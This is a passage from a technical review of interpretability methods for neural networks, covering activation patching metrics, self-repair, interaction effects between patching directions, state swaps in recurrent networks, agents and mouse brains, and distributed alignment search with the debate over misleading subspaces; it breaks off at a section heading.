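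Other measures can rank sites differently. Suppose a model chooses between only two answers and starts with an LD of −4 on each of two prompts. Swaps at two sites then have these effects:

| Site | LD after the swap, prompt 1 / prompt 2 | Mean gain in LD | Mean gain in probability | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | −1 / −1 | 3.0 | 0.25 | 0 of 2 |
| Y | 1 / −4 | 2.5 | 0.36 | 1 of 2 |

Site X matters more than site Y when measured by logit difference, but less when measured by probability or accuracy. Probability changes little when one answer is far ahead and quickly when the two are nearly tied. Accuracy changes only when one answer overtakes the other. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most, partly because components add their outputs to the residual stream, so the logit difference is roughly a sum of their contributions.

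The choice of metric matters in real models too. Zhang and Nanda repeated the factual-recall experiment on GPT-2 XL with pairs of real prompts. The total effect at the subject's last token was 4.33 times that at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference.

Probability can also miss components that make the right answer less likely. In a standard test, GPT-2 small must complete "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Two of its heads make "Mary" less likely. In the corrupted run, "Mary" had a probability of only 0.03, so restoring either head could lower it by at most 0.03. As a result, measuring probability missed one of the heads, while measuring the logit difference detected both.

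The logit difference also has a weakness, because it rises when the wrong answer's score drops for any reason. In the example above, a swap that breaks the model and leaves "Paris" and "Rome" with equal scores raises the LD from −2 to 0, which counts as a recovery of 0.4 even if "Paris" has become no more likely.

### Choosing the second prompt

A swap can reveal only what differs between the two runs. If one prompt asks which country Angela Merkel leads and the other asks the same about Joe Biden, swaps can find the states that distinguish the two politicians, but not the parts of the model that recognise a question about political leaders, because that information is the same in both runs. A test of a regime therefore needs a donor and recipient that are in different regimes but otherwise as similar as possible. This is hard to arrange in reasoning traces, because the text usually changes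 when the model moves from calculating to checking.

Zhang and Nanda compared two ways to corrupt a prompt: adding noise to a word's vector, as Meng and colleagues did, and replacing the word with a similar one. For factual recall in GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak in the middle layers. With word replacement, the peak was between a fifth and a half as high.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts more than the information it is meant to remove. Some heads in GPT-2 small copy the correct name in the John and Mary task. On clean prompts, these heads directed 58 per cent of their attention to that name. When a word was replaced, they attended just as clearly to the name that was now correct. With noise, they split their attention, 26 per cent to one name and 21 per cent to the other. Restoring the heads that influence where these heads attend recovered the full logit difference after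 word replacement (1.04) but only about half of it after noise (0.49). Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend word replacement, though they tested only the effect of restoring clean states in corrupted runs. Off-distribution states are also a problem for swaps between natural prompts.

Which heads a swap detects also depends on which words are changed. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", swaps detected one of the three main name-copying heads. When they instead changed the two names at the start of the sentence, almost every combination of methods detected all three.

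### Complete and partial sites

If a researcher copies the states of all tokens at one layer of a transformer from a donor run into another run, every later layer receives exactly what it received in the donor run, so the next-token probabilities must match the donor's. Recovery is therefore 1 at every layer, whatever the task and whether or not the fitted dynamics are right, which makes the swap a check on the code but no evidence about the mechanism.

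Some single positions are complete for the same reason. Before the first layer, two prompts that differ in one word differ only at that word, so copying its vector is the same as editing the prompt. After the last layer, the model computes the next token from the final position alone. A map of single-position swaps must therefore begin at the changed word and end at the last token. The findings are the layers and positions through which the information travels in between. Meng and colleagues called the strong effect just before the answer unsurprising and described the one at the last token of the subject as a discovery.

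A search that includes a complete site will always find a perfect score. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) reports the highest recovery across all layers and a range of positions, which averages 1.000 for models from the Qwen, Phi, Llama and OLMo families. The search includes the state that enters the first layer, so this result follows from the architecture if the two runs differ in a single token and the search covers that token's position. The paper presents its scores as evidence only that a strong causal route exists, not that every layer takes part equally.

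Copying the state at one position in a middle layer may have no effect, because later layers can still use the recipient run's information at the other positions. This applies to the sentence-end states that Harrasse and colleagues fitted.

Swapping in a full layer's state from the donor run is enough to reproduce the donor's output only for the next token. When the model generates a second token, that token passes through all the lower layers, where it attends to keys and values from the recipient run. To reproduce the donor's whole continuation, researchers must also copy the lower layers' cache. The swap changes what later tokens attend to at the swapped layer only if it happens before that layer computes its own keys and values.

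### Repair by later layers

Corrupting a state can have a small effect because later layers make up for the damage. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they disabled one attention layer of a language model, another compensated. Heimersheim and Nanda put the compensation at about 70 per cent, which makes an important component look less than a third as important as it is.

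Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for single heads on ordinary text. They compared how much a head directly adds to the correct token's logit with how much that logit falls when they replace the head's output with one from an unrelated text. If a head adds 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families and sizes, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the logit rose when they replaced the head's output.

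Perhaps 30 per cent of the repair happens without a backup component. A transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its length before computing the logits. Removing a head's output often shortens the residual stream, so the division shrinks everything else less. Suppose the right token has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and removing the head lowers the divisor by about 2 per cent. The remaining 14.5 grows to 14.79, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5.

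A researcher who pushes a network's state into another regime may see it drift back. The rule fitted to the network's dynamics may predict this return, but a general tendency of the network to undo disturbances could also cause it.

### Interactions that grow with the distance between runs

The AND and OR networks are extreme cases of a general problem. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the two directions of patching differ by an interaction term:

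interaction = Y(clean) − Y(corrupted, with the clean state) − Y(clean, with the corrupted state) + Y(corrupted)

Here Y is the output measure, such as the logit difference. The loss from corrupting a state equals the gain from restoring it plus the interaction. For component A, the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 in the AND network and 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 in the OR network. They use "natural indirect effect" to mean the loss from corrupting a state, while Vig and colleagues use it to mean the gain from restoring one, so figures under that name are not always comparable.

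The interaction arises because the rest of the residual stream bypasses the swapped component, and later layers combine the two in nonlinear ways. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that its size is at most the product of three quantities: how far the component's output moves between the two runs, how far the bypass moves, and how strongly the later computation curves. In a network whose output is the component times the bypass, the growth is easy to see. Let both equal 1 in the corrupted run and 1 + d in the clean run:

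| Distance d | Gain from restoring the component | Loss from corrupting it | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 12 | 9 |

At a small distance the directions nearly agree, and at a large one they differ by a factor of four.

Language models show the same pattern. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues changed one word from singular to plural, GPT-2 small's heads ranked almost identically in the two swap directions, with a rank correlation of 0.996. In the John and Mary task, the correlation was 0.919 when they exchanged the names and 0.509 when they replaced them with three unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation for unrelated names was only 0.15. This also explains why Vig and colleagues, who changed a single word, found that direct and indirect effects added up to roughly the total effect.

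Only restoring heads, or only corrupting them, can give a misleading picture of which ones matter. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues restored one name-copying head, the logit difference rose by 2.575, more than for any other head. Corrupting the same head lowered it by only 0.294, which ranked the head twelfth. Nine heads that detect the repeated name all ranked in the top 26 when corrupted, but only one of them did when restored.

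A negative interaction indicates backup in the OR network, but it is not a reliable sign of backup in general. Three of the four backup heads that behave most like the main name-copying heads had about the same effect whether or not those main heads were intact. Finding out which components replace each other requires swapping them in combination. The effects of groups are not additive either. Corrupting the 26 heads known to perform the task lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but corrupting all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68, because the other 118 heads, which help the model while the 26 are working, hurt it when they are not.

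In tests of recovered dynamics, a donor state from a run on a different problem with a different text is likely to produce larger interactions than one from a closely matched run. Swapping in both directions shows how large these interactions are, but requires one more run.

### Searching for planning sites in Qwen3

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, swapped whole states to find out where language models keep information about a future word. They gave models the first line of a rhyming couplet and the start of the second, for example "She felt a sudden sense of fright" followed by "and hoped that". The second line has to end in a word that rhymes with "fright". The model could retrieve "fright" from the first line when it produces that word, or it could work out the rhyme at the line break and use that later.

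The donor prompt was identical except for the last word of the first line, such as "fear" instead of "fright". Ma and Rui copied the donor's state at that word or at the line break and measured how often the completion rhymed with the donor's word. One successful swap produced "and hoped that someone would appear". They used five pairs of prompts and 20 completions per pair, and tested each layer separately as well as all layers at once. These are the results for the six Qwen3 models, in per cent with 95 per cent intervals:

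| Qwen3 model | Last word, all layers | Line break, all layers | Last word, best single layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 1 [0, 5] | 7 [3, 14] | barely above 0 |
| 1.7B | 15 [9, 23] | 2 [1, 7] | barely above 0 |
| 4B | 42 [33, 52] | 7 [3, 14] | 48 [25, 72] |
| 8B | 53 [43, 62] | 2 [1, 7] | 54 [35, 72] |
| 14B | 63 [53, 72] | 7 [3, 14] | 73 [46, 97] |
| 32B | 76 [67, 83] | 1 [0, 5] | 74 [55, 93] |

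The steady rise in the first column mostly reflects how well the models rhyme. Since the prompts differ in one word, replacing that word's state at every layer is almost the same as putting the donor's word in the prompt. The 0.6B model scores 1 per cent because it rarely rhymes, so its line-break result is weak evidence of where it would store a plan. The comparison is informative for the larger models, especially the 32B model, which scores 76 per cent at the word and 1 per cent at the line break. A linear probe could nevertheless decode the coming rhyme from the 32B model's state at the line break.

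The intervals for all layers treat the 100 completions as independent, although they come from only five pairs. The single-layer intervals come from resampling the pairs and are much wider. For the 4B model, the interval around 48 per cent is [25, 72], whereas 100 independent completions would give about [38, 58]. Three of the Qwen3 models have a line-break interval for all layers of [3, 14], which excludes zero, although Ma and Rui write that Gemma-3-27B, from another model family, is the only model whose interval does. These small rates probably reflect accidental rhymes, since the 0.6B model reaches 7 per cent at the line break and only 1 per cent with the donor's word itself.

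For single layers, the line-break intervals in Qwen3 extend up to 21 per cent, so the data do not rule out a modest effect. Resampling also can't account for kinds of couplets missing from the sample. Two smaller Gemma models have intervals of exactly [0, 0] because none of their five pairs responded. Even if 45 per cent of all couplets responded, a random sample of five would contain none that did about one time in twenty. A larger experiment, which added the average difference between two rhyme groups to the state, also found no effect at the line break in Qwen3-32B.

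In Qwen3-32B, swapping the state at the last word worked even in late layers, when the original rhyme could already have reached the line break through many earlier layers. When the two positions carry different rhymes, the model uses the one at the word. The line break might still help when they carry the same rhyme, like a component of the OR network. To test this, one could corrupt the states at the line break and the word, separately and together, and measure the logits of rhyming words, because a rhyme rate can miss small contributions.

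The method can detect a plan at the line break, as it did in Gemma-3-27B. Swapping the state there at every layer redirected 67 per cent of completions [57, 75], and swapping it at layer 33 alone redirected 63 per cent [48, 78]. Around layer 30, the effect of swapping the state at the rhyme word fell sharply while the effect at the line break rose. Ma and Rui traced this shift to five attention heads that attend from the line break to the rhyme word. Swapping any one of these heads, or the top three together, had no measurable effect. Swapping all five redirected 46 per cent of completions, and 57 per cent when Ma and Rui changed only the heads' input from the rhyme word.

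## Swapping and perturbing states in recurrent networks, agents and brains

The past can affect a recurrent network only through its state, so a run that receives another run's state should then behave like that run when both get the same inputs. Suppose a network counts tokens, and the donor run has read five while the recipient run has read two. If a researcher overwrites the recipient's state with the donor's, the recipient should count the next token as the sixth.

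Swapping the full state of a recurrent network guarantees this outcome. The same state and inputs always lead to the same next states, whatever the network has learned, so the full state is a complete site for the entire continuation, not just the next token. A swap is informative only if its outcome is uncertain, for instance because the researcher copies only part of the state or because the network may store information about its past elsewhere.

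### Counting in recurrent networks and small transformers

Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained both kinds of network to count, using sequences that contain no numerals. Each sequence has 1 to 20 demonstration tokens followed by a trigger token. The network must then produce the same number of response tokens, and then an end token.

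The recurrent networks were GRUs and LSTMs, two common types that use gates to control what they keep in memory. Grant and colleagues proposed that they store a single running count, which rises with every demonstration token and falls with every response, plus a marker for the current phase. This predicts what happens if only the count changes hands. Take a recipient that has read one demonstration token and the trigger and has given one response, so that it should now stop. The donor has read three demonstration tokens and no trigger. With the donor's count and its own phase, the recipient should give three more responses before it stops. (A swap of the whole state would also transfer the phase, and the network would go back to expecting demonstration tokens.)

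Grant and colleagues used training to find the directions that carry the count, and their swaps copied only those directions. After these swaps, on a version of the task with several kinds of demonstration token, GRUs continued exactly as predicted in 95 per cent of trials and LSTMs in 99 per cent. In GRUs, the swaps failed more often when the numbers were large or far apart, which suggests that the count lies on a continuous scale rather than in a set of separate symbols.

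Copying individual neurons worked much less well. In an LSTM with 20 units, two units visibly tracked the count, but swapping both produced the predicted continuation in only 40 per cent of trials. The errors had no regular pattern, such as being off by one. Presumably the rest of the state still carried the recipient's count.

Grant and colleagues swapped a whole hidden state in two-layer transformers. In these models, only the second layer can pass on what the first has computed at another token, so if later tokens rely on a running count, they must read it from the first layer's output. The researchers replaced this vector at the latest response token with one from another sequence. The model still matched the recipient's original continuation in 96 per cent of trials, and in 95 per cent on a version with filler tokens that prevent the model from reading the count off the token positions.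 If the vector had summarised the past, the model would have given as many further responses as the donor still had to give. It would then have matched the original continuation only by coincidence, in roughly a tenth of trials if the swaps were spread evenly over the sequences.

The swap had almost no effect because these transformers recompute the count at every step from all the earlier tokens. Grant and colleagues confirmed this in a one-layer model on a simplified task. The model's attention layer sums a contribution from every token, and they could, with 100 per cent accuracy, change where the model stopped by adding or subtracting one token's contribution.

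They also prove that if a network must compute each state from the state at the previous token, every update takes one attention layer, because a layer can use only what the layer below has already computed. A 32-layer transformer can therefore make at most 32 such updates in a row. The proof doesn't apply to quantities that one layer can compute from all earlier tokens at once, such as a count. But it matters for fitted models like Harrasse and colleagues', in which the state at each sentence depends on the state at the sentence before. If a solution has more sentences than the network has layers, the network could follow such a rule literally only by using the text it writes to carry the state forward, an option that Grant and colleagues also note.

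### Giving a maze agent the memory of a solved maze

An agent's actions affect what it observes next, so copying its entire hidden state into a different situation does not guarantee the donor's behaviour. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, studied agents that learn to navigate mazes and play simple video games. In the main maze task, a GRU agent sees only the 3 × 3 cells around it in a random 10 × 10 maze. When it reaches the goal, it goes back to the start but keeps its hidden state. After some exploration, it settles into repeating a short route, and its hidden state then follows a closed loop.

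The researchers took a hidden state from a settled run, put it into an agent at the start of an episode, and measured how long the agent took to settle. To find out which part of the state mattered, they used canonical correlation analysis to find the directions along which hidden states correlated most strongly with pictures of the corresponding routes. They then expressed the state from the settled run in these directions, replaced some of its values with random numbers, and converted the result back into a hidden state.

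| Hidden state at the start | Most common time to settle |
|---|---|
| Zero | about 250 steps |
| Donor state, complete | about 50 steps |
| Donor state, top correlated directions kept, all others randomised | about 50 steps |
| Donor state, top correlated directions randomised, all others kept | about 250 steps |

The third row shows that the top directions are sufficient for the gain, and the fourth shows that they are necessary. Noise alone probably doesn't explain the loss in the fourth row, because randomising all the other directions did no harm. The noise didn't stop the agent from working either, since the agent still explored and settled about as quickly as one that starts with no memory. However, these times are the peaks of histograms, so they don't show how many agents took much longer.

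Li and colleagues do not report swapping in a donor state from a different maze, which would be a useful further test. If the state encodes a particular route, the agent should start to follow the other maze's route and run into walls. If the state only makes the agent stop exploring and head for a goal, it should matter less which maze it came from.

Li and Liu (2025) had already described the same kind of agent in *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*. Their paper reports the same four conditions with the same peaks, so the two papers probably describe a single experiment. The earlier paper adds that the agents reached the goal in 96 per cent of 10,000 new mazes, and that injecting random values or weakly correlated directions gave a negligible gain. It also states that perturbing the key directions doubled the agent's path length and halved its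 success rate. This would be stronger evidence than a slower start that the agent depends on those directions, but the claim appears only in the introduction, and the histograms show only the time to settle.

### Stopping and exaggerating switches between regimes

The maze experiments show that the agent uses its hidden state, but they don't test a model with regimes. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent networks to reproduce the output statistics of hidden Markov models, whose regimes are known in advance. A hidden Markov model jumps at random between a few hidden states, each with its own probabilities for the possible outputs. The networks received only random noise as input.

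Torre and colleagues found that such a network has only one resting point in total, rather than one for each hidden state of its target. Without noise, activity settled there from every starting state. With noise, it followed a closed orbit, moving slowly through regions with different output probabilities and quickly between them. They also used targets with up to five hidden states arranged in a chain, and the number of slow regions did not grow with the number of states. Instead, the output weights separated positions on the same orbit more finely. A five-state model would describe the outputs of such a network very well, even though the network does not have five separate regions corresponding to the states.

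In a network trained on two states, Torre and colleagues identified two groups of three "kick neurons", one group for each direction of switching. These neurons are silent while the network's activity stays in a slow region and start to fire when the activity leaves it. Two larger populations accumulate the noise and eventually push the kick neurons over their threshold.

To test this account, the researchers silenced the kick neurons or doubled their activity. They started each altered run from the same state as a normal run and gave it the same noise, so any difference came from the intervention. When they silenced the kick neurons, the network's activity stayed trapped in its slow region. When they doubled the kick neurons' activity, the network switched but overshot the other region. Removing or doubling the noise that reaches the kick neurons through the larger populations had the same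 two effects. When the researchers made the same changes to neurons outside those populations, the network kept switching normally.

The silencing result is especially convincing because the intervention is so small. The kick neurons are already at zero in the slow regions, so silencing them changes nothing until a switch would begin. The overshoot from doubling their activity is harder to interpret because doubling may produce states that the network never reaches by itself.

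### What a return after a push shows

Researchers can also test recovered dynamics by pushing the state off its usual path and seeing where it goes. Li and colleagues added random noise to agents' hidden states after those states had settled into loops. In mazes and most of the games, the states soon returned to their loops. In Bossfight and Bigfish, two games with many moving objects, they took much longer. The researchers interpret the loops as limit cycles, closed paths that attract nearby states.

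If a network returns to its old path after being perturbed, this shows that the disturbance dies out under the inputs the network is receiving. Much simpler systems do the same. For example, suppose a single unit follows h(t+1) = 0.5 · h(t) + x(t), with an input x that alternates between 1 and 0. The unit soon alternates between 4/3 and 2/3. If a researcher adds 3 to it, the deviation shrinks to 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375 over the next three steps, and the unit is soon back on its old path. This happens even if no other part of the network uses the unit's value. The rhythm comes from the input, and h decays to zero if the input stops.

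The speed of the return can help distinguish candidate rules, but only if the measure captures it. Li and colleagues compare a disturbed run with an undisturbed one over 1,000 steps and average the logarithm of the factor by which the distance between them changes at each step. This average was negative for trained networks and positive for untrained ones. However, because the logarithms add up to the logarithm of the total change, the average depends only on the first and last distances and cannot distinguish a quick return from a slow one. Li and Liu report a typical value of −0.004 for a trained agent. If the decay were steady, a disturbance would take about 170 steps to halve. Elsewhere they write that stable cycles often have values between −0.1 and −0.4, which would halve a disturbance within two to seven steps.

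A stable loop may also be unrelated to successful behaviour, as Li and colleagues show. They recorded what an agent sees on its route and fed this sequence repeatedly to a trained network, starting from 100,000 random hidden states. Many different stable loops emerged, but most of them produced the wrong actions, and Li and colleagues call these "ghost orbits". In a real maze, a wrong action would change the next observation, so the loop would break up. Only a few small clusters of loops produced the actions that keep the agent on its route.

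A theorem in the same paper helps explain why loops are so common. If a network reduces the distance between any two states at every step, a repeating input drives it into the same loop wherever it starts. The agent's network can't reduce distances everywhere, since it has many loops for the same input. If it did, the effect of an injected memory would also fade, unless the agent's first few actions changed what it saw next.

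A stronger test pushes the state both away from an attracting loop and along it. The state should return after a push away from the loop, but a push along a loop that the system generates itself should leave it permanently ahead or behind. If the input sets the rhythm, as in the single-unit example, the state realigns with the input. The same contrast between the two directions exists for attractors of other shapes, and a team of neuroscientists has tested it in living brains.

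### Pushing along and off a line attractor in mice

A line attractor is a row of states at any of which activity can stay. A simple version has two variables:

- x₁(t+1) = x₁(t) + u₁(t)
- x₂(t+1) = 0.5 · x₂(t) + u₂(t)

Three pushes of 1 along x₁ raise x₁ from 0 to 3, where it stays. A push along x₂ fades within a few steps and leaves x₁ at 3. A system like this can hold a quantity, such as an animal's level of arousal, after the cause has gone.

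Nair, Karigo and colleagues (2023), in *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state*, found a pattern of this kind in a model fitted to recordings from mice. The recordings alone could not show whether the neurons sustain their own activity or follow a slowly rising input. The invented word-problem trace has the same ambiguity, since either an internal switch or a change in the text could explain the data.

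Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, addressed it by stimulating individual neurons. Their method requires holding the mouse's head still, which prevents fighting, so the mice watched another mouse attack an intruder. In freely moving mice, about 70 per cent of the neurons that contributed to the line attractor were the same whether the animal fought or watched.

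The researchers fitted the recordings with a switching model of the type Linderman and colleagues had applied to the Lorenz system. It had a slow dimension, x₁, along the line and a faster one, x₂, across it. They then removed the other mice and used light to stimulate five neurons at a time, chosen from those that contributed most to x₁ or to x₂. Each pulse lasted 2 seconds, with 20 seconds between pulses. The fitted model predicted that the effects of successive pulses would add up for x₁ neurons but not for x₂ neurons.

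Both predictions held. In eight mice, activity along x₁ decayed slowly after each pulse but did not return to its starting level, so the next pulse took it higher. It stopped accumulating after the third pulse, which suggests that the line has a limited length. In seven mice, pulses to x₂ neurons briefly displaced activity, which then returned to roughly where it had been.

In the most informative experiment, the researchers first moved activity along the line by stimulating x₁ neurons, then pushed it off the line by stimulating x₂ neurons. Activity returned to its new position on the line, whereas a system with a single resting point would have returned to the original baseline. This result therefore supports a line of stable states, which a return to the original baseline could not do.

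Stimulating randomly chosen neurons outside both dimensions did not move activity along either one. The build-up also appeared in x₁ neurons that the researchers had not stimulated, even when they excluded every cell within 50 micrometres of a target, so the persistence isn't just a property of the stimulated cells. Since the other mice were gone, a slowly rising input from watching them can't explain it either, although a loop through another part of the brain might contribute.

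This is good evidence for the fitted rule, because Vinograd and colleagues fitted it before they stimulated any neurons. It is not evidence that behaviour depends on the line attractor, because the stimulation did not obviously change what the restrained mice did. Other researchers have provoked aggression by reactivating neurons that respond when a mouse watches a fight, but those may not be the neurons that form the line attractor.

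In a companion study, *Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor*, Liu, Nair and colleagues (2024) briefly inhibited neurons in the same region in three freely moving female mice. Activity left the line during the inhibition and then returned to the nearest stable point on it. Their model predicted this recovery even though they had excluded the inhibition and the 20 seconds after it from its data. But they pushed activity only off the line, not along it, and the new input that freely moving animals constantly receive could itself have brought the activity back.

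## Swapping only a learned part of the state

A whole-state swap transfers everything at a site, such as both the count and the phase in Grant and colleagues' recurrent networks. A regime model predicts that copying only the regime will make the recipient start checking its own calculation, with its own numbers. Testing this requires a swap that moves the regime and leaves the rest of the state in place.

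Copying selected neurons rarely achieves this, because networks tend to spread one variable over many neurons and use each neuron for several variables. In the counting networks, swapping trained directions worked far better than swapping individual neurons, but training the directions introduces other problems.

### Distributed alignment search

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced the standard method, distributed alignment search (DAS). The researcher starts with a small algorithm that the network might be carrying out, and picks one of its intermediate variables. DAS then looks for k directions in the state that play the part of this variable. A swap has three steps:

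1. Multiply the donor's and the recipient's state by a rotation matrix R, which expresses the same vectors in new coordinates.
2. Overwrite the recipient's first k coordinates with the donor's.
3. Rotate back and let the network continue from the edited state.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes this as activation patching in a transformed basis. With a single direction d of length one, the edited state is

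h′ = h(recipient) + (d · Δ) d, where Δ = h(donor) − h(recipient).

The dot product d · Δ is the distance between the two states along d. The swap moves the recipient state by that distance along d and leaves it unchanged in every perpendicular direction.

Finding R requires many pairs of inputs. For each pair, the algorithm predicts the answer that should follow if only the chosen variable takes its value from the other input. The loss is −log p(predicted answer), where p is the probability that the network gives this answer when it continues from h′. Gradient descent adjusts R to lower the total loss while the network's weights stay fixed. The researcher chooses the layer and k, although *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a variant that also learns k. A related search can align the states of two different networks.

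The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network's answer matches the algorithm's prediction.

### An example with two neurons

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that computes "p and q" from two inputs that are each 0 or 1. Its two neurons are

- h₁ = 0.940 p − 0.342 q
- h₂ = 0.342 p + 0.940 q

and it answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8. This happens only when both inputs are 1. The weights are the cosine and sine of 20 degrees, so the hidden layer is simply the input rotated by 20 degrees.

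Suppose the algorithm stores p and q separately, and a swap should transfer only p. The recipient has p = 0 and q = 1, and the donor has p = 1 and q = 1, so the recipient should output "true" after the swap. Copying the donor's first neuron into the recipient gives h₁ = 0.598 and h₂ = 0.940, which add up to 1.54, and the network outputs "false". The first neuron also contains some information about q, so the swap transferred a mixture of p and q.

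Rotating back by 20 degrees separates the inputs. The state's position along the direction d = (0.940, 0.342) is exactly p. Swapping along d gives the state (0.598, 1.282), whose coordinates sum to 1.88, and the network outputs "true".

There are 16 combinations of donor and recipient. Swapping the first neuron gives the predicted answer in 15 of them, an IIA of 94 per cent. Swapping along the direction d gives it in all 16. Swapping the whole state gives it in only 12, because that also transfers q.

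DAS has to learn such a rotation. In one experiment, Geiger and colleagues trained networks to judge whether two pairs of objects match, meaning that the objects are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. With DAS, an algorithm that first judges each pair separately reached an IIA of 100 per cent in the best setting. A brute-force search through groups of neurons reached 60 per cent, and the neurons that most closely matched the learned directions reached 73 per cent. These figures are the best of three runs on the training data. An alternative algorithm that stores the identity of the first object stayed near 50 per cent, which is about what guessing would give.

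A perfect score can mislead about what the directions contain. In BERT, DAS found directions that seemed to store whether one word implies another, again with an IIA of 100 per cent. A second search inside those directions split them almost perfectly into one part for each word's identity, so the site held the two words, and later layers could work out the relation from them. Similarly, directions that seem to carry a "checking" regime could hold only some features of the last sentence.

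### A direction that works through an unused route

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that a learned direction can control the output through a route the network does not normally use. Their simplest example has three hidden units. For an input x, the units hold x, 0 and x, and the output is their sum with weights 0, 2 and 1, so the network copies its input.

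The third unit carries the signal. The first is called disconnected because it varies with the input but does not affect the output. The second is dormant. It would affect the output if it changed, but it is 0 for every input.

The next swap is along the direction halfway between the first two units, d = (1, 1, 0)/√2, with x = 5 in the donor and x = 1 in the recipient. The states differ by (4, 0, 4), so d · Δ is 4/√2 and the recipient's state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 · 2 + 1 = 5, the same as the donor's, even though the swap left the third unit unchanged. The swap used the difference in the disconnected first unit to set the dormant second unit to 2, a value that no input produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* distinguishes such harmful departures from a network's natural states from harmless ones.

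Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small, on the John and Mary task. They trained directions to encode which of the two names comes first. Swapping this information should make the model answer "John" instead of "Mary". They compared the residual stream with the inside of the MLP, both at the last token in layer 8. The MLP is a block without attention that expands the 768 numbers of the residual stream to 3,072 and then compresses the result back to 768. The compression discards at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions, so the MLP has many disconnected directions.

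| State swapped | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP state | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A fall of 100 per cent brings the two names level. The learned MLP direction closes almost half of the gap, although swapping the whole MLP state slightly widens it, and most of the effect disappears without the disconnected part. The residual-stream direction keeps most of its effect. (No direction there is disconnected from everything downstream, so for this row Makelov and colleagues removed the part that the main name-copying heads do not read.)

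Overfitting is an unlikely explanation, because the test sentences used new names, objects and templates. An MLP with random weights contained a direction with a larger effect than the learned one. Makelov and colleagues therefore expect misleading directions in any MLP that lies between two components that exchange a variable through the residual stream. They recommend running DAS on the residual stream and checking its results by other means, such as finding which components write to the direction.

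They also consider another possible explanation for the −8 per cent, that the MLP contains two groups of directions that both carry the name order and cancel out. They find this less plausible, partly because of the random weights and partly because such exact cancellation would have to be common.

### The reply by Wu and colleagues

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Inputs normally make a state vary along directions that the next computation ignores, so a good direction can also have a disconnected part. They apply the removal test to the third unit of the three-unit network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Removing the disconnected part changes the unit's direction from (0, 0, 1) to (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along this new direction moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead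 of 5, so the test would wrongly reject the unit.

The result depends on leaving the remainder shorter than length one. Scaling it up to that length, as Makelov and colleagues' code does, eliminates the loss of effect and moves the output all the way to 5, although Wu and colleagues write that scaling would make the loss even larger. The misleading direction also keeps its full effect with scaling, and without scaling it keeps 40 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for the third unit. The output depends only on the direction (0, 2, 1), and every remainder points along it. The removal test cannot separate the right direction from the misleading one in this network, with or without scaling.

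Their objections to the language-model experiments are stronger. They regard a direction that flips 4.2 per cent of answers as the result of a failed search. They report IIA of around 85 per cent in their own work on another model, and in the John and Mary task they reached 70 per cent in the residual stream and 4 per cent in the MLP. A relative fall in the logit difference can also look large when the probabilities have barely changed. For example, if a model gives its answer a probability of 0.505 and a swap lowers this to 0.5025, the logit difference has halved.

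Makelov and colleagues defended their measure by pointing out that several components usually share a task. For example, four heads write the name-order signal, so a component that closes nearly half of the gap is important even if it rarely flips an answer alone. This defence fits their results, since the average gap was about 3.5 logits, not close to zero.

Makelov and colleagues also found directions in the MLPs of GPT-2 XL that change a recalled fact, for instance from Paris to Rome. Wu and colleagues object that each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts, so it only had to produce a fixed answer. They suspect that many directions could do that and that none of them would work for other facts.

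Both sides accept that swapping the MLP direction has an effect that swapping the whole MLP does not, but they disagree about what to call it. Wu and colleagues would regard a well-supported case as a discovery about the network's latent causal structure, while Makelov and colleagues regard it as a mistake about how the network performs the task. Makelov and colleagues concede that the labels in the three-unit example depend on the choice of coordinates, since a rotation can exchange the roles of the right and the misleading direction. Their case for GPT-2 depends on treating the MLP and the residual stream as separate parts with different functions. The −8 per cent figure is more relevant to the claim that a network depends on a recovered regime in its ordinary runs, because the whole-state swap transfers every actual difference between the two runs at that site.

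### Why a part can have a larger effect than the whole

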